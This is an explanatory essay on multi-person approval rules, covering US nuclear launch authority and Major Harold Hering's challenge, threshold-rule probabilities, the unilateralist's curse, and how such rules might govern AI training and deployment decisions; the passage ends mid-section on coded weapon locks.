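# Two-Person Rules, Multi-Key Authorization and Sole Nuclear Launch Authority

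## What approval rules do, and the two errors they trade off

An approval rule specifies whose consent an action needs. Some rules require several people to consent. Many banks, for example, open a vault only when two employees bring their keys. Other rules let one official decide. US nuclear forces use both kinds of rule. No member of a missile crew can launch alone, but the president may order a launch without anyone else's consent. Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a missile crew in 1973, made a well-known challenge to this combination.

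Hering had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War before instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California taught him how the two officers of a launch crew check an order against each other and turn their keys together, so that neither can act alone. He recalled in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary about his case, that he was "very satisfied with the checks and balances at the crew member level". When a class discussion turned to pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would attack first, he noticed that nobody had described any check on the person who gives the order. He called this "a complete void or blackout". After class he asked the instructor about it, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

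In Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the journalist Ron Rosenbaum phrases Hering's question as how a crewman can know that a launch order is lawful and "comes from a sane president". The parts of the letter that Hering read for Radiolab are more guarded. He wrote that he had some doubt whether he might one day have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order". He would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be placing blind faith in the judgment of one man, whose health, personality and political interests might all affect that judgment.

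The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. Slate reports that the Air Force said a launch officer had no "need to know" how to tell whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being". He lost his security clearance and his expected promotion, and after two years of appeals the Air Force discharged him in 1975 (Hering says he was "ordered to be retired"). General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, which was in charge of the missiles, wrote that Hering had kept attaching conditions to his promise to turn the key, such as believing that the order was legal and that the circumstances called for it. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had never used those words. On either account, the Air Force wanted crews to judge whether an order was genuine and leave its merits to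 somebody else.

### Deciding on an action and carrying it out

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the two-person rule as requiring at least two certified people who know the task whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step. The rule protects against a crew member who makes a mistake, loses his mind or is working for an enemy. It does not protect against a president who makes a terrible decision, because a crew that launches on a genuine presidential order has done nothing unauthorized.

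Hering had encountered the difference between deciding on an action and carrying it out. One person may decide whether the action will happen, even if many people are needed to carry it out. Suppose that a bank manager alone may order the vault opened, while two clerks with different keys must open it. Requiring both keys stops a clerk from stealing alone, but it doesn't stop a manager who wants to steal, because the manager can order the clerks to open the vault. Adding a third clerk and a third key would not constrain the manager either.

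American nuclear forces have the same structure. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the US Congress, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order the use of nuclear weapons, and military leaders must transmit and carry out the order. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard in 2017 that the president's authority is the same whether or not the country is under attack. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, said on Radiolab that the president could go ahead even if everybody in the room thought it was a bad idea. Practically every nuclear-armed state appears to give a single head of state the authority to order nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*.

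Many people must act between the president's decision and a launch, but the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that one of them would refuse a rash or ill-advised order. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, cites Air Force doctrine under which the choice to use nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one". Officers who accept that doctrine have little reason to judge whether an order is wise. They do have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Wellerstein describes counting on disobedience when a rash order arrives through the proper channel in the proper format as "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient", though he grants that the military would somehow avoid carrying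 out an obviously deranged command.

Under any approval rule, a person who could physically obstruct an action, but whose training, orders and career all push towards compliance, seems a weak safeguard. He should not count as an approver, meaning a person or body whose consent the rule requires. The question an approver has to answer also matters. A missile officer checks whether the order is authentic but does not judge its merits, whereas the second signatory on a company cheque may have to judge whether the company should be paying at all.

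### Who can start an action and who can stop it

An initiative right is the power to make an action happen without others' consent. The holder of an ordinary bank account has this right over her money, because she can pay a bill with her signature alone. A veto right is the power to stop an action that others want. If a charity's bank will honour a cheque only when both the chair and the treasurer sign it, each has a veto right but neither has an initiative right.

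People often confuse the right to initiate an action with the right to veto it when they ask who "controls" something. The president has the right to initiate nuclear use, and nobody else has a veto. By his own account, Hering assumed that somebody higher up must have a veto and wanted the Air Force to confirm it; he was not claiming one for himself.

Many organizations spread the power to approve across a larger group through a threshold rule, also written k-of-n, under which an action goes ahead once any k of n approvers consent. If the charity has five trustees and its bank accepts a cheque signed by any two of them, it follows a two-of-five rule. No trustee can make a payment alone or block one alone, because a payment needs two signatures and the other four trustees can supply them. The vault with two keyholders follows a two-of-two rule, so either keyholder can keep the door shut. Two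 rules that both require two approvals can therefore give one stubborn, absent or dishonest person very different amounts of power.

At the other extreme, any one person's consent is enough. Anyone in a building may set off the fire alarm, because a needless evacuation does far less harm than a fire that nobody reported. Factories often combine the two approaches, letting any worker stop the production line but requiring a supervisor's agreement to restart it. A designer can give the power to stop and the power to start to different people.

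### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

An approval rule can fail in two ways. Wrongful approval lets a harmful action go ahead, as when both of the charity's officers sign a cheque to a supplier that does not exist. Wrongful refusal blocks or fatally delays an action that should go ahead. For example, the staff go unpaid because the chair is abroad when the wages fall due. This second error can happen without anyone making a judgment. If an action is worth taking only within a certain time, an approver who is asleep or out of reach has the same effect as one who says no.

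If the people and their information stay the same, requiring another signature generally makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Better information can reduce both, as when the charity's officers can look up a supplier's records in a minute. Whether a stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A charity can apologize for paying its staff a day late, but it may never recover money it has sent to a fraudster.

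With nuclear weapons, both errors could be catastrophic. According to a Department of Defense handbook, people who work with these weapons speak of the "always/never rule", which requires a weapon to work every time the president orders its use and never to detonate in any other circumstances. The handbook treats these as different engineering problems. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as intended, while safety concerns how things fail, including in a plane crash or a fire. The safety limits are numerical. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive.

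Some of the hardware shows how the two halves conflict. Designers include a part called a weaklink, which the weapon needs in order to detonate, and build it to fail early under abnormal heat or force so that the weapon stops working in an accident. Not every warhead has every safety feature, because designers weigh safety against performance. One type of explosive is much less likely to go off by accident, but it is also heavier and bulkier, which rules it out for some weapons.

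The same tension applies to people. An officer with scruples looks like an asset for "never" but a risk for "always", because he may not turn his key when ordered to. In 1970, three years before Hering's question, a lieutenant named VanderMolen told his superiors on the launch officers' course that he did not believe he could launch missiles if required to. A counselling report quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977) found his moral convictions genuine and suggested that he could do well in other work. Three days after the report's date, the Air Force convened a board on his case.

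Defenders of the Air Force's position add that such doubts do harm long before any order arrives. Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening to answer it in kind. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that deterrence fails if the other side does not believe the retaliation will come. On this view, crews who decide for themselves whether to obey would make the threat less believable, so even a visible chance of wrongful refusal makes war more likely.

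This is a serious argument, but it is strongest for retaliation. Hering was troubled by the pre-emptive strike, where the other side has not yet attacked and the case for instant obedience is harder to make. The Congressional Research Service reports that participants in the Washington debate agree that a president whose country was under nuclear attack would have no time to seek approval from Congress or other officials. Some of them argue that he could take the time to consult Congress in less extreme circumstances. If they are right, using a single rule for both situations means accepting a large risk of wrongful approval in the slower case for the sake of speed in the faster one.

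Hering's case also shows that one system can make this trade-off differently at different levels. For launch crews, the United States accepts some risk that a proper launch will fail for lack of a second person, in return for a lower risk that one person launches without orders. It makes the opposite choice for the president, who can order a launch alone. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the presidential system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

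### The same choices in artificial intelligence

Some decisions about artificial intelligence raise the same problem. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. A developer sets the weights in a training run, a long computation that adjusts them step by step until the model performs well on its training tasks. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, a run can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a thief who copies them escapes any approval rules the developer has adopted. Deployment, which means putting the model to use, is internal when the developer's own staff and systems use it, for instance to write software or do research, and external when customers or the public do. Internal deployment can begin well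 before outsiders know that the model exists.

A rule could require several approvals to start a large AI training run, copy a model's weights or deploy the model. A company might require two engineers to approve every transfer of its model weights but let its chief executive alone decide to release the model. That would protect it against a rogue engineer but leave the chief executive's judgment unchecked, much as launch keys check the officers who carry out a launch order but not the president who gives it. Approvers could also make either error, by allowing a model that helps someone carry out a devastating attack or by holding back one that would have helped to defend against it.

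Anyone writing or judging such a rule must decide how many approvals to require, how to prevent people from getting around them, how to keep the approvers from all failing together, and when one person should decide alone. A further difficulty for frontier AI is that a rule binds only those who are subject to it. Would requiring several parties to approve training and deployment stop the people most likely to do harm, or would it mainly delay developers who would have acted well anyway?

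## Setting the number of approvals an action needs

A short formula shows how much a stricter rule reduces wrongful approvals and how much it adds to wrongful refusals. Suppose that n approvers judge a proposal separately, that each consents with probability p, and that one approver's answer reveals nothing about another's. Under a k-of-n threshold rule, the action goes ahead with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n.

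Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j approvers out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j of them consent, and the sum covers every outcome with enough consents. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses this formula to study how organizations accept or reject projects, with one value of p for good projects and a lower value for bad ones.

In this example, each approver consents to a harmful action one time in ten and to a good action nine times in ten. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the probability that exactly two approvers consent to a harmful action is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three do is 0.001. A harmful action therefore passes 2.8% of the time. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

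| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Good actions that pass | Correct approvers needed to carry a good action | Correct approvers needed to stop a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 81% | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 72.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% | 1 | 3 |

Moving from one approver to a 2-of-2 rule cuts wrongful approvals from 10% of harmful actions to 1%, but raises wrongful refusals from 10% of good actions to 19%. Both errors are rarer under a 2-of-3 rule than with a single approver, because two correct approvers outvote one who is mistaken. This advantage depends on the approvers making their mistakes independently, and the rule takes up three people's time.

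Larger groups can do better. With the same approvers, a 3-of-5 rule passes about 0.9% of harmful actions and 99.1% of good ones. Sah and Stiglitz point out that decisions approach perfection as the group grows, provided that the required share of consents lies between the approvers' consent rates for bad and good projects. Real organizations stop well short of this because every extra review costs money. Extra members may also be less able or less careful, which can cancel the benefit of a larger group. *Optimum committee size* (Karotkin and Paroush, 2003) treats this as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of members.

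A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can still count how many people it takes to approve or stop an action, as in the table's last two columns. Under a k-of-n rule, a good action needs k approvers who judge it correctly. Stopping a harmful one takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves too few people to reach k. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one honest approver can stop a harmful action even if the other two have taken bribes, but one corrupt approver can also block every good action. A 2-of-3 rule still works with one bad approver, whether that person approves harmful actions or blocks good ones. Tolerating two bad approvers takes a group of at least five, with a threshold of three.

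### Weighing the two errors

Suppose that an organization reviews 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful. With one approver, 10 harmful actions and 8,910 good ones go ahead. Under a 2-of-2 rule, 1 harmful action and 8,019 good ones do. The extra approver has therefore stopped nine harmful actions and blocked 891 good ones, which is 99 good actions lost for each harmful one prevented. With these numbers, 2-of-2 beats one approver only if

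share of harmful proposals × loss from each > share of good proposals × gain from each.

When 1% of proposals are harmful, an extra approver is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful proposal is more than 99 times the gain from a good one. That ratio is plausible for handing over a nuclear weapon but unlikely for an office purchase. The condition is this simple because the extra approver lowers the pass rates of harmful and good proposals by the same nine percentage points. With other error rates, each side of the comparison must also be multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the approvers' consent rate for that kind of proposal.

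Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a discussion paper that became a 1986 article of the same title, reach a closely related condition by comparing two ways of organizing an economy. In a "polyarchy", two firms can each take up a project, so a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance with the other. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau screens projects and passes the ones it likes to a higher bureau, which must also accept them. The hierarchy is a 2-of-2 rule carried out in sequence, and the polyarchy lets either of two screeners say yes. (An ordinary chain of command, in which the boss can overrule everyone below, is neither.)

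If both systems use equally able screeners, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two systems treat a project differently only when the screeners disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth doing on average. With the approvers in the table, 18% of good proposals and 18% of harmful ones would get mixed reviews, so the organization would learn nothing from a mixed review about whether a proposal is good. One approval should therefore be enough if accepting a randomly chosen proposal is worth the risk; otherwise, both approvers should have to agree.

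The 1988 article extends this reasoning to any threshold. The danger ratio is the left side of the condition above divided by the right side. For three approvers with the error rates in the table, 2-of-3 is the best threshold when the danger ratio is between one-ninth and nine. Unanimity is better only above nine. If 1% of proposals are harmful, that means a loss more than 891 times the gain. An organization that has a 2-of-2 rule and can recruit a third approver also does better to let any two of the three approve, unless the danger ratio is above nine.

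The best number of approvals depends on the approvers' habits as well as the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best when approvers are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one and a random project would break even on average. The best threshold is higher if approvers are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one and a random project would lose money on average. If each approver passes 99% of good actions but also half of harmful ones, a 2-of-3 rule would pass half of all harmful actions, no better than a single approver. Requiring all three would cut that to 12.5% and still pass 97% of good actions. Unanimity would block many more good actions if the approvers were careful reviewers who often said no.

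### Approvers who adjust to the rule

So far each approver's error rates have stayed fixed, but people may judge differently when they know that somebody else will check. In the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz give each screener a noisy estimate of a project's profit and let the screener choose the lowest estimate to accept. Bureaus in a hierarchy accept lower estimates than firms in a polyarchy, because each bureau knows that the other also checks. Nobody rechecks what a firm accepts, and some of the projects that reach it have already been rejected by another firm.

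In their worked example, this adjustment makes the polyarchy do better when gains and losses are equal and fewer than half of the projects are good, whereas with fixed error rates the hierarchy did better on a poor set of projects. The reversal depends heavily on the example's assumption that no bad project can look better than a certain level. A firm can therefore set its bar high enough to reject every bad project, and giving good projects a second chance then carries no risk. Few reviewers of dangerous actions could set such a bar. More generally, adding a second check may make the first one laxer, so the 1% in the table may be too optimistic for a 2-of-2 rule.

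An approver may also have a good reason to ignore her own doubts. Suppose that three people share the same aims, follow a 3-of-3 rule and face a danger ratio of one. If one of them sees a warning sign, her answer matters only if both colleagues consent, because either refusal would block the proposal. With the error rates in the table, two consents multiply the odds that the action is good rather than harmful by 81, and her warning sign reduces that factor to nine. She should therefore consent. If her colleagues reason the same way, all three will consent to proposals that worry them, and the unanimity rule will provide little protection.

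Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove a general version of this. When members of a group have identical preferences and decide by a qualified majority rule, voting according to one's own information is rational only if the group has the best rule of that type. In the example above, 3-of-3 becomes the best threshold when the danger ratio passes nine, which is also when the worried approver should start refusing. Sah and Stiglitz had concluded that good screeners would follow their own evidence whatever the threshold, but they let each screener choose only between following the evidence and doing the opposite. This excluded the person who approves everything, who is the main worry for somebody designing a safety rule. Setting a threshold higher than the stakes justify can therefore backfire even among well-meaning approvers.

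### When one approver copies another

Independence is the most fragile assumption behind the table. Suppose that a share c of the time, the second approver simply copies the first, and that she judges for herself the rest of the time. A harmful action then passes a 2-of-2 rule with probability

0.1c + 0.01(1 − c).

At c = 0.9 this is 9.1%, barely better than the 10% for one approver. Good actions pass 89.1% of the time, so the copying approver blocks few of those either. She mostly adds delay and makes it look as if two people have checked.

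Copying also removes most of the advantage of 2-of-3. If the other two approvers both copy the first 90% of the time and all three judge independently otherwise, harmful actions pass at about 9.3% and good ones at 90.7%. Requiring more signatures cannot bring the rate for harmful actions below 9%, because that is how often the first approver makes a mistake and everyone else repeats it. Getting the existing approvers to judge more independently is therefore worth more than adding another signature. Copying is also only one of several reasons that approvers may fail together.

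### The time it takes to get an answer

Approvers take time to reply, and the threshold determines whose reply the others have to wait for. A simple model assumes that everyone will consent once reached, that all of them receive the request at once, and that reply times are exponentially distributed with mean T. This means that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the wait has already been. The average time to k consents out of n is then

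T × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)].

A single approver takes an average of T to reply. With three approvers, the first reply arrives after T/3 on average, and one of the remaining two people replies after a further T/2. A 2-of-3 rule therefore takes 0.83T, which is faster than a single approver. A 2-of-2 rule takes 1.5T and a 3-of-3 rule takes 1.83T, because both must wait for the slowest approver.

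An average delay can hide the long delays that do damage. Suppose that T is ten minutes and the action is worthless after thirty. A single approver replies in time 95.0% of the time. If two approvers must both consent, they do so in time 90.3% of the time, and if three must all consent, 85.8%. If any two of three are enough, the figure rises to 99.3%. These figures come from the threshold formula, with p as the chance that an approver replies before the deadline. Adding a third approver to a 2-of-2 rule, while still requiring only two approvals, is therefore a simple way to reduce delay.

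Asking people one after another is slower, taking 2T on average to get two consents and 3T to get three. Sah and Stiglitz note that hierarchies have the longest delays for this reason, but asking in sequence can save effort because the higher bureau never sees what the lower one has rejected. With the approvers in the table, a sequential 2-of-2 rule would need 1.1 reviews on average for a harmful proposal and 1.9 for a good one. An organization whose proposals are nearly all good would therefore save little work in return for the extra waiting.

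### When anyone can act alone

Under the table's last rule, any one of three people can take the action, and 27.1% of harmful actions pass. This rule applies, even if nobody chose it, whenever several people can each act without having to agree first. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, expecting that they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

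*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and gives the rabbits as an example. In the paper's model, N unbiased agents all want the common good. Each estimates the value of an initiative with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

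The effect is large even for small groups. Suppose the initiative's true value is −1 and agents' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. A majority vote among the same five would approve the initiative only about 3% of the time. The five agents have the same information in both cases, but voting makes the outcome depend on the middle estimate instead of the highest.

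Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to share their evidence, although this may be slow, and it defeats the purpose if the dangerous act is publishing the evidence. Another is for an agent who cannot consult the others to assume that her estimate is the most favourable and discount it, as a sensible bidder at an auction does. In one version of the model, where good and harmful initiatives are equally common, an agent on her own should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

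People can also keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow an existing law, hold a majority vote or act only if they believe that a majority would agree. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the next year. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Sole authority therefore removes the curse, but it leaves the group exposed to any flaws in that person's judgment.

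Limiting a vote to those able to act may skew the result, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. It may also leave out millions of others who would have to live with the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. They see a case for excluding the fifth nation, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. But excluding it would not stop it from spraying, and a threshold rule removes the unilateralist's curse only if it binds everyone who could act alone.

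### Objections to the unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that if earlier societies were far too deferential, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

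An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that this concession rules out any general principle. It says that loyalty, punishment and the habit of going along with others already hold people back, so another reason to defer would slow progress in general. The essay cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. But these examples cannot show how often acting alone turns out well, because nobody compiles the failures. Tubman and Schindler also rejected the aims of the regimes they opposed, whereas the model concerns people who share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg. Such cases limit where the model applies but do not show that it is wrong.

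Another commenter on the essay points out that a majority may reflect only one person's judgment. If 90% of a population takes its view from the same teacher, an action the teacher opposes looks unilateral even when the other 10% have each thought about it independently and all support it. Copying is again the problem, because a majority vote counters the curse only to the extent that the voters have judged for themselves.

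Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics and asks how often the problem occurs in practice. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. An entrepreneur with a long-shot idea will probably fail, but society gains from letting many people try. In both cases, one person's consent starts a process that others can still stop. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such process exists, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, including future artificial intelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a version of the curse for a race to build human-level AI, in which those who most fear a rival's carelessness have the most reason to hurry.

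His argument suggests that an early step may need only one approver if a later reviewer can undo it. That reason for requiring only one approver no longer applies once the action is irreversible and nobody else will review it.

### Starting, stopping and the single veto

The curse also applies when any one of several people can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic person then decides. If five people must all consent to an action worth +1, with the same errors as before, they will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest estimate that is lower than everyone else's. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies this to groups that worry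 about dangerous information. If any reviewer on a board can suppress a text, the board is as exposed to one person's error as a group in which any member can publish it.

Many safety rules nevertheless require several people to start an action and let one person stop it. This makes sense when a mistaken stop does little harm and a mistaken start does a great deal. Suppose that three people watch an action that is already under way, and each would independently stop a harmful one 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If any of them may stop it, they catch 99.9% of harmful actions but also interrupt 27.1% of good ones. That may be tolerable if an interruption only wastes an afternoon. If it permanently prevents the action, each of the three has a veto, and the rule produces as many wrongful refusals as a unanimity rule.

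The power to stop an action should therefore come with a way to restart it. For example, one person could halt an action for 24 hours, after which it would resume unless two of three approvers extended the halt. Without a limit on repeated halts, one objector could block the action indefinitely by halting it each time it resumed.

This arrangement fails when inaction is dangerous. Halting a vaccination campaign during an epidemic causes deaths each day, and nobody should be able to carelessly order a hospital ventilator switched off. When an action must happen within minutes, such as retaliation against a nuclear attack, there is no time for a restart vote, so one person's pause has the same effect as a final refusal. A designer should make the outcome that people could not reverse the next day harder to bring about, whether it results from acting or from stopping.

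Designers should choose just as carefully how a rule treats silence. Sah and Stiglitz show that "go ahead once either of two people accepts" and "go ahead unless both veto" are the same rule if communication costs nothing. They differ when somebody fails to answer, because the first counts silence as a refusal and the second counts it as acceptance. The sale of a dangerous pathogen should therefore require explicit consent, while a flood warning should go out unless it is vetoed.

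## Making sure one person cannot act alone: locks, keys and split codes

A rule that requires two approvals achieves little if one person can carry out the action anyway. A charity may require two signatures on every cheque, but a treasurer who knows the online banking password can still make a payment alone. Designers try to build the rule into the equipment, so that a person acting alone lacks something required to do it. The Air Force's Minuteman III missiles are the best-known example.

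### Launching a Minuteman missile

Minuteman crews work in pairs on 24-hour shifts in launch control centres 60 feet underground, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported after the Air Force demonstrated the launch sequence to journalists. When a launch order arrives, both officers check that it is genuine by comparing its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them, so neither can get the code alone.

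The crew then enables the missiles, using a code sent with the order. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, compares this to cocking a pistol. To fire, the crew must turn a key and three switches at the same time, which one person cannot do alone. An older control centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* had two keys instead, with switches 12 feet apart.

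Even then, the missiles don't launch, because the key turn sends them only one "vote" and they need a second from a different crew. The squadron's five crews can all take part, because a crew can send its vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, according to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The second vote can also come from an airborne command post. Wiese adds that the Air Force can set the missiles to respond to radio commands from such an aircraft even if every underground crew is out of action. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent a launch, but it creates another route that the Air Force has to guard.

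The other crews also have some power to stop a launch. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that crews can detect and cancel an unauthorized attempt, and that a delay of about 30 minutes gives them time to do so. In October 2010, a squadron in Wyoming lost contact with its 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. Blair argued that if a rogue crew had sent a launch command just beforehand, nobody could have cancelled it and the missiles would have launched. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an Air Force spokesman said that the public was never in danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that early evidence pointed to a failed part.

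Blair's scenario is hard to reconcile with an officer's statement, quoted by Wiese, that "one crew can't launch by themselves". If a lone crew's command takes effect unless someone cancels it, a communications failure that kept the other crews from cancelling would let one crew launch alone. If a second vote is always necessary, the rogue crew would have needed an accomplice or someone able to imitate the aircraft's signal. The public accounts don't show which is right.

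A crew might also misuse its power to cancel by blocking a launch the president had ordered. Wiese says that several crews together can override one that tries this, so a single crew can interfere with a launch but not veto it.

### Why the rule has two layers

The Minuteman procedure puts one threshold rule inside another. Both officers in a crew must act for the crew to vote, and two of the five crews must vote for the missiles to launch. Suppose that each officer obeys a valid order with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A crew then votes with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and fails to vote with probability 0.0975. The probability that at least two of five crews vote is

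1 − 0.0975^5 − 5 × 0.9025 × 0.0975^4 = 0.9996.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no crew votes and that exactly one does.

Suppose that each officer would join an unauthorized launch with probability 0.01. Both officers in a given crew would then join with probability 0.0001. There are ten ways to choose two crews out of five, so the launch succeeds with probability of about 10 × 0.0001² = 0.0000001, or one in ten million. The table compares this with simpler rules that use the same officers.

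| Who must act | Valid order carried out | Unauthorized launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers in a single crew | 90.25% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both officers in any one of five crews | 99.999% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both officers in any two of five crews | 99.96% | 1 in 10 million |
| Any four of the ten officers | 99.99999% | 1 in 500,000 |

The last two rules both need four people, but the nested rule requires them to form two complete crews. Only 10 of the 210 possible groups of four from the ten officers meet that condition, so the nested rule is about 20 times safer against unauthorized launches. However, it also makes a valid order slightly more likely to fail.

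The 0.95 is an assumption. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) reports that US Strategic Command requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out, but the results are classified. Some failures, such as a broken radio link, would also affect many crews at once. Under Strategic Command's instruction, 99% connectivity between the airborne command post and the missile sites is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96% is unacceptable.

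Independence is even less plausible for unauthorized launches. Officers who conspire do not decide separately, because one of them recruits the others and looks for people likely to agree. Suppose a conspiracy has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking hold in the squadron, and each officer then has a 50% chance of joining. Both officers in a given crew would join with probability 0.25, and at least two of the five crews would take part 37% of the time. The overall chance of an unauthorized launch would then be about one in 27,000, 370 times higher than before.

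A forged order that passed every check would be worse still, because the crews would treat it as valid and carry it out 99.96% of the time. Adding crews or keys would not help, since every honest officer would unknowingly help the forger. Protection against either threat has to come from something the crews do not have.

### How submarines differ

A submarine at sea has no neighbouring crew to vote on a launch. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, must agree that an order is valid, and the weapons officer must also confirm it. Different officers hold different keys, each in a safe that the others cannot open. Missile crews on land and at sea both compare the order with codes from a safe, but submarines have an extra step involving two senior officers, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine.

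Some of the keys on a submarine are in a safe whose combination arrives only with the launch order, so the crew could not open it beforehand even if everyone aboard wanted to launch. That makes the channel that carries the order the weak point. Blair wrote in Time that an investigation in the 1990s found an unprotected electronic back door into the network that sends launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy overhauled its system as a result.

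Keeping the combination ashore also means that a submarine could be unable to fire if everyone able to send the combination were dead. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the computer scientist Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), the British government worried about this and chose to store the material needed for arming in safes controlled by the submarine's officers. The British arrangement is more likely to work after a devastating attack, but it relies more on the officers aboard.

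### Two keys for two governments

Everyone with a key on a Minuteman base works for the same president, but two governments divided control of the Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain in the late 1950s. Royal Air Force crews operated the 60 missiles at bases in eastern England until 1963, while the United States kept ownership of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

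This was a 2-of-2 rule for governments. Britain and the United States had agreed to make any launch decision jointly, so each could veto the other. The two officers took their orders from different governments, which made this a stronger check than two keys under one commander, because a British prime minister might refuse a launch that an American president wanted. Canada accepted a similar arrangement in 1963 for American warheads on its Bomarc air-defence missiles.

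A dual-key system works only if nobody can get around the lock. The American officer on a Thor base was surrounded by British forces, who could in principle have taken his key or tried to bypass the switch it operated. Nobody seriously expected the British to do this, but the United States had also stationed nuclear weapons in countries it trusted less.

### Coded locks on the weapons

Anderson quotes a description of those weapons by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Visitors to an airfield in Germany found an aircraft ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb.

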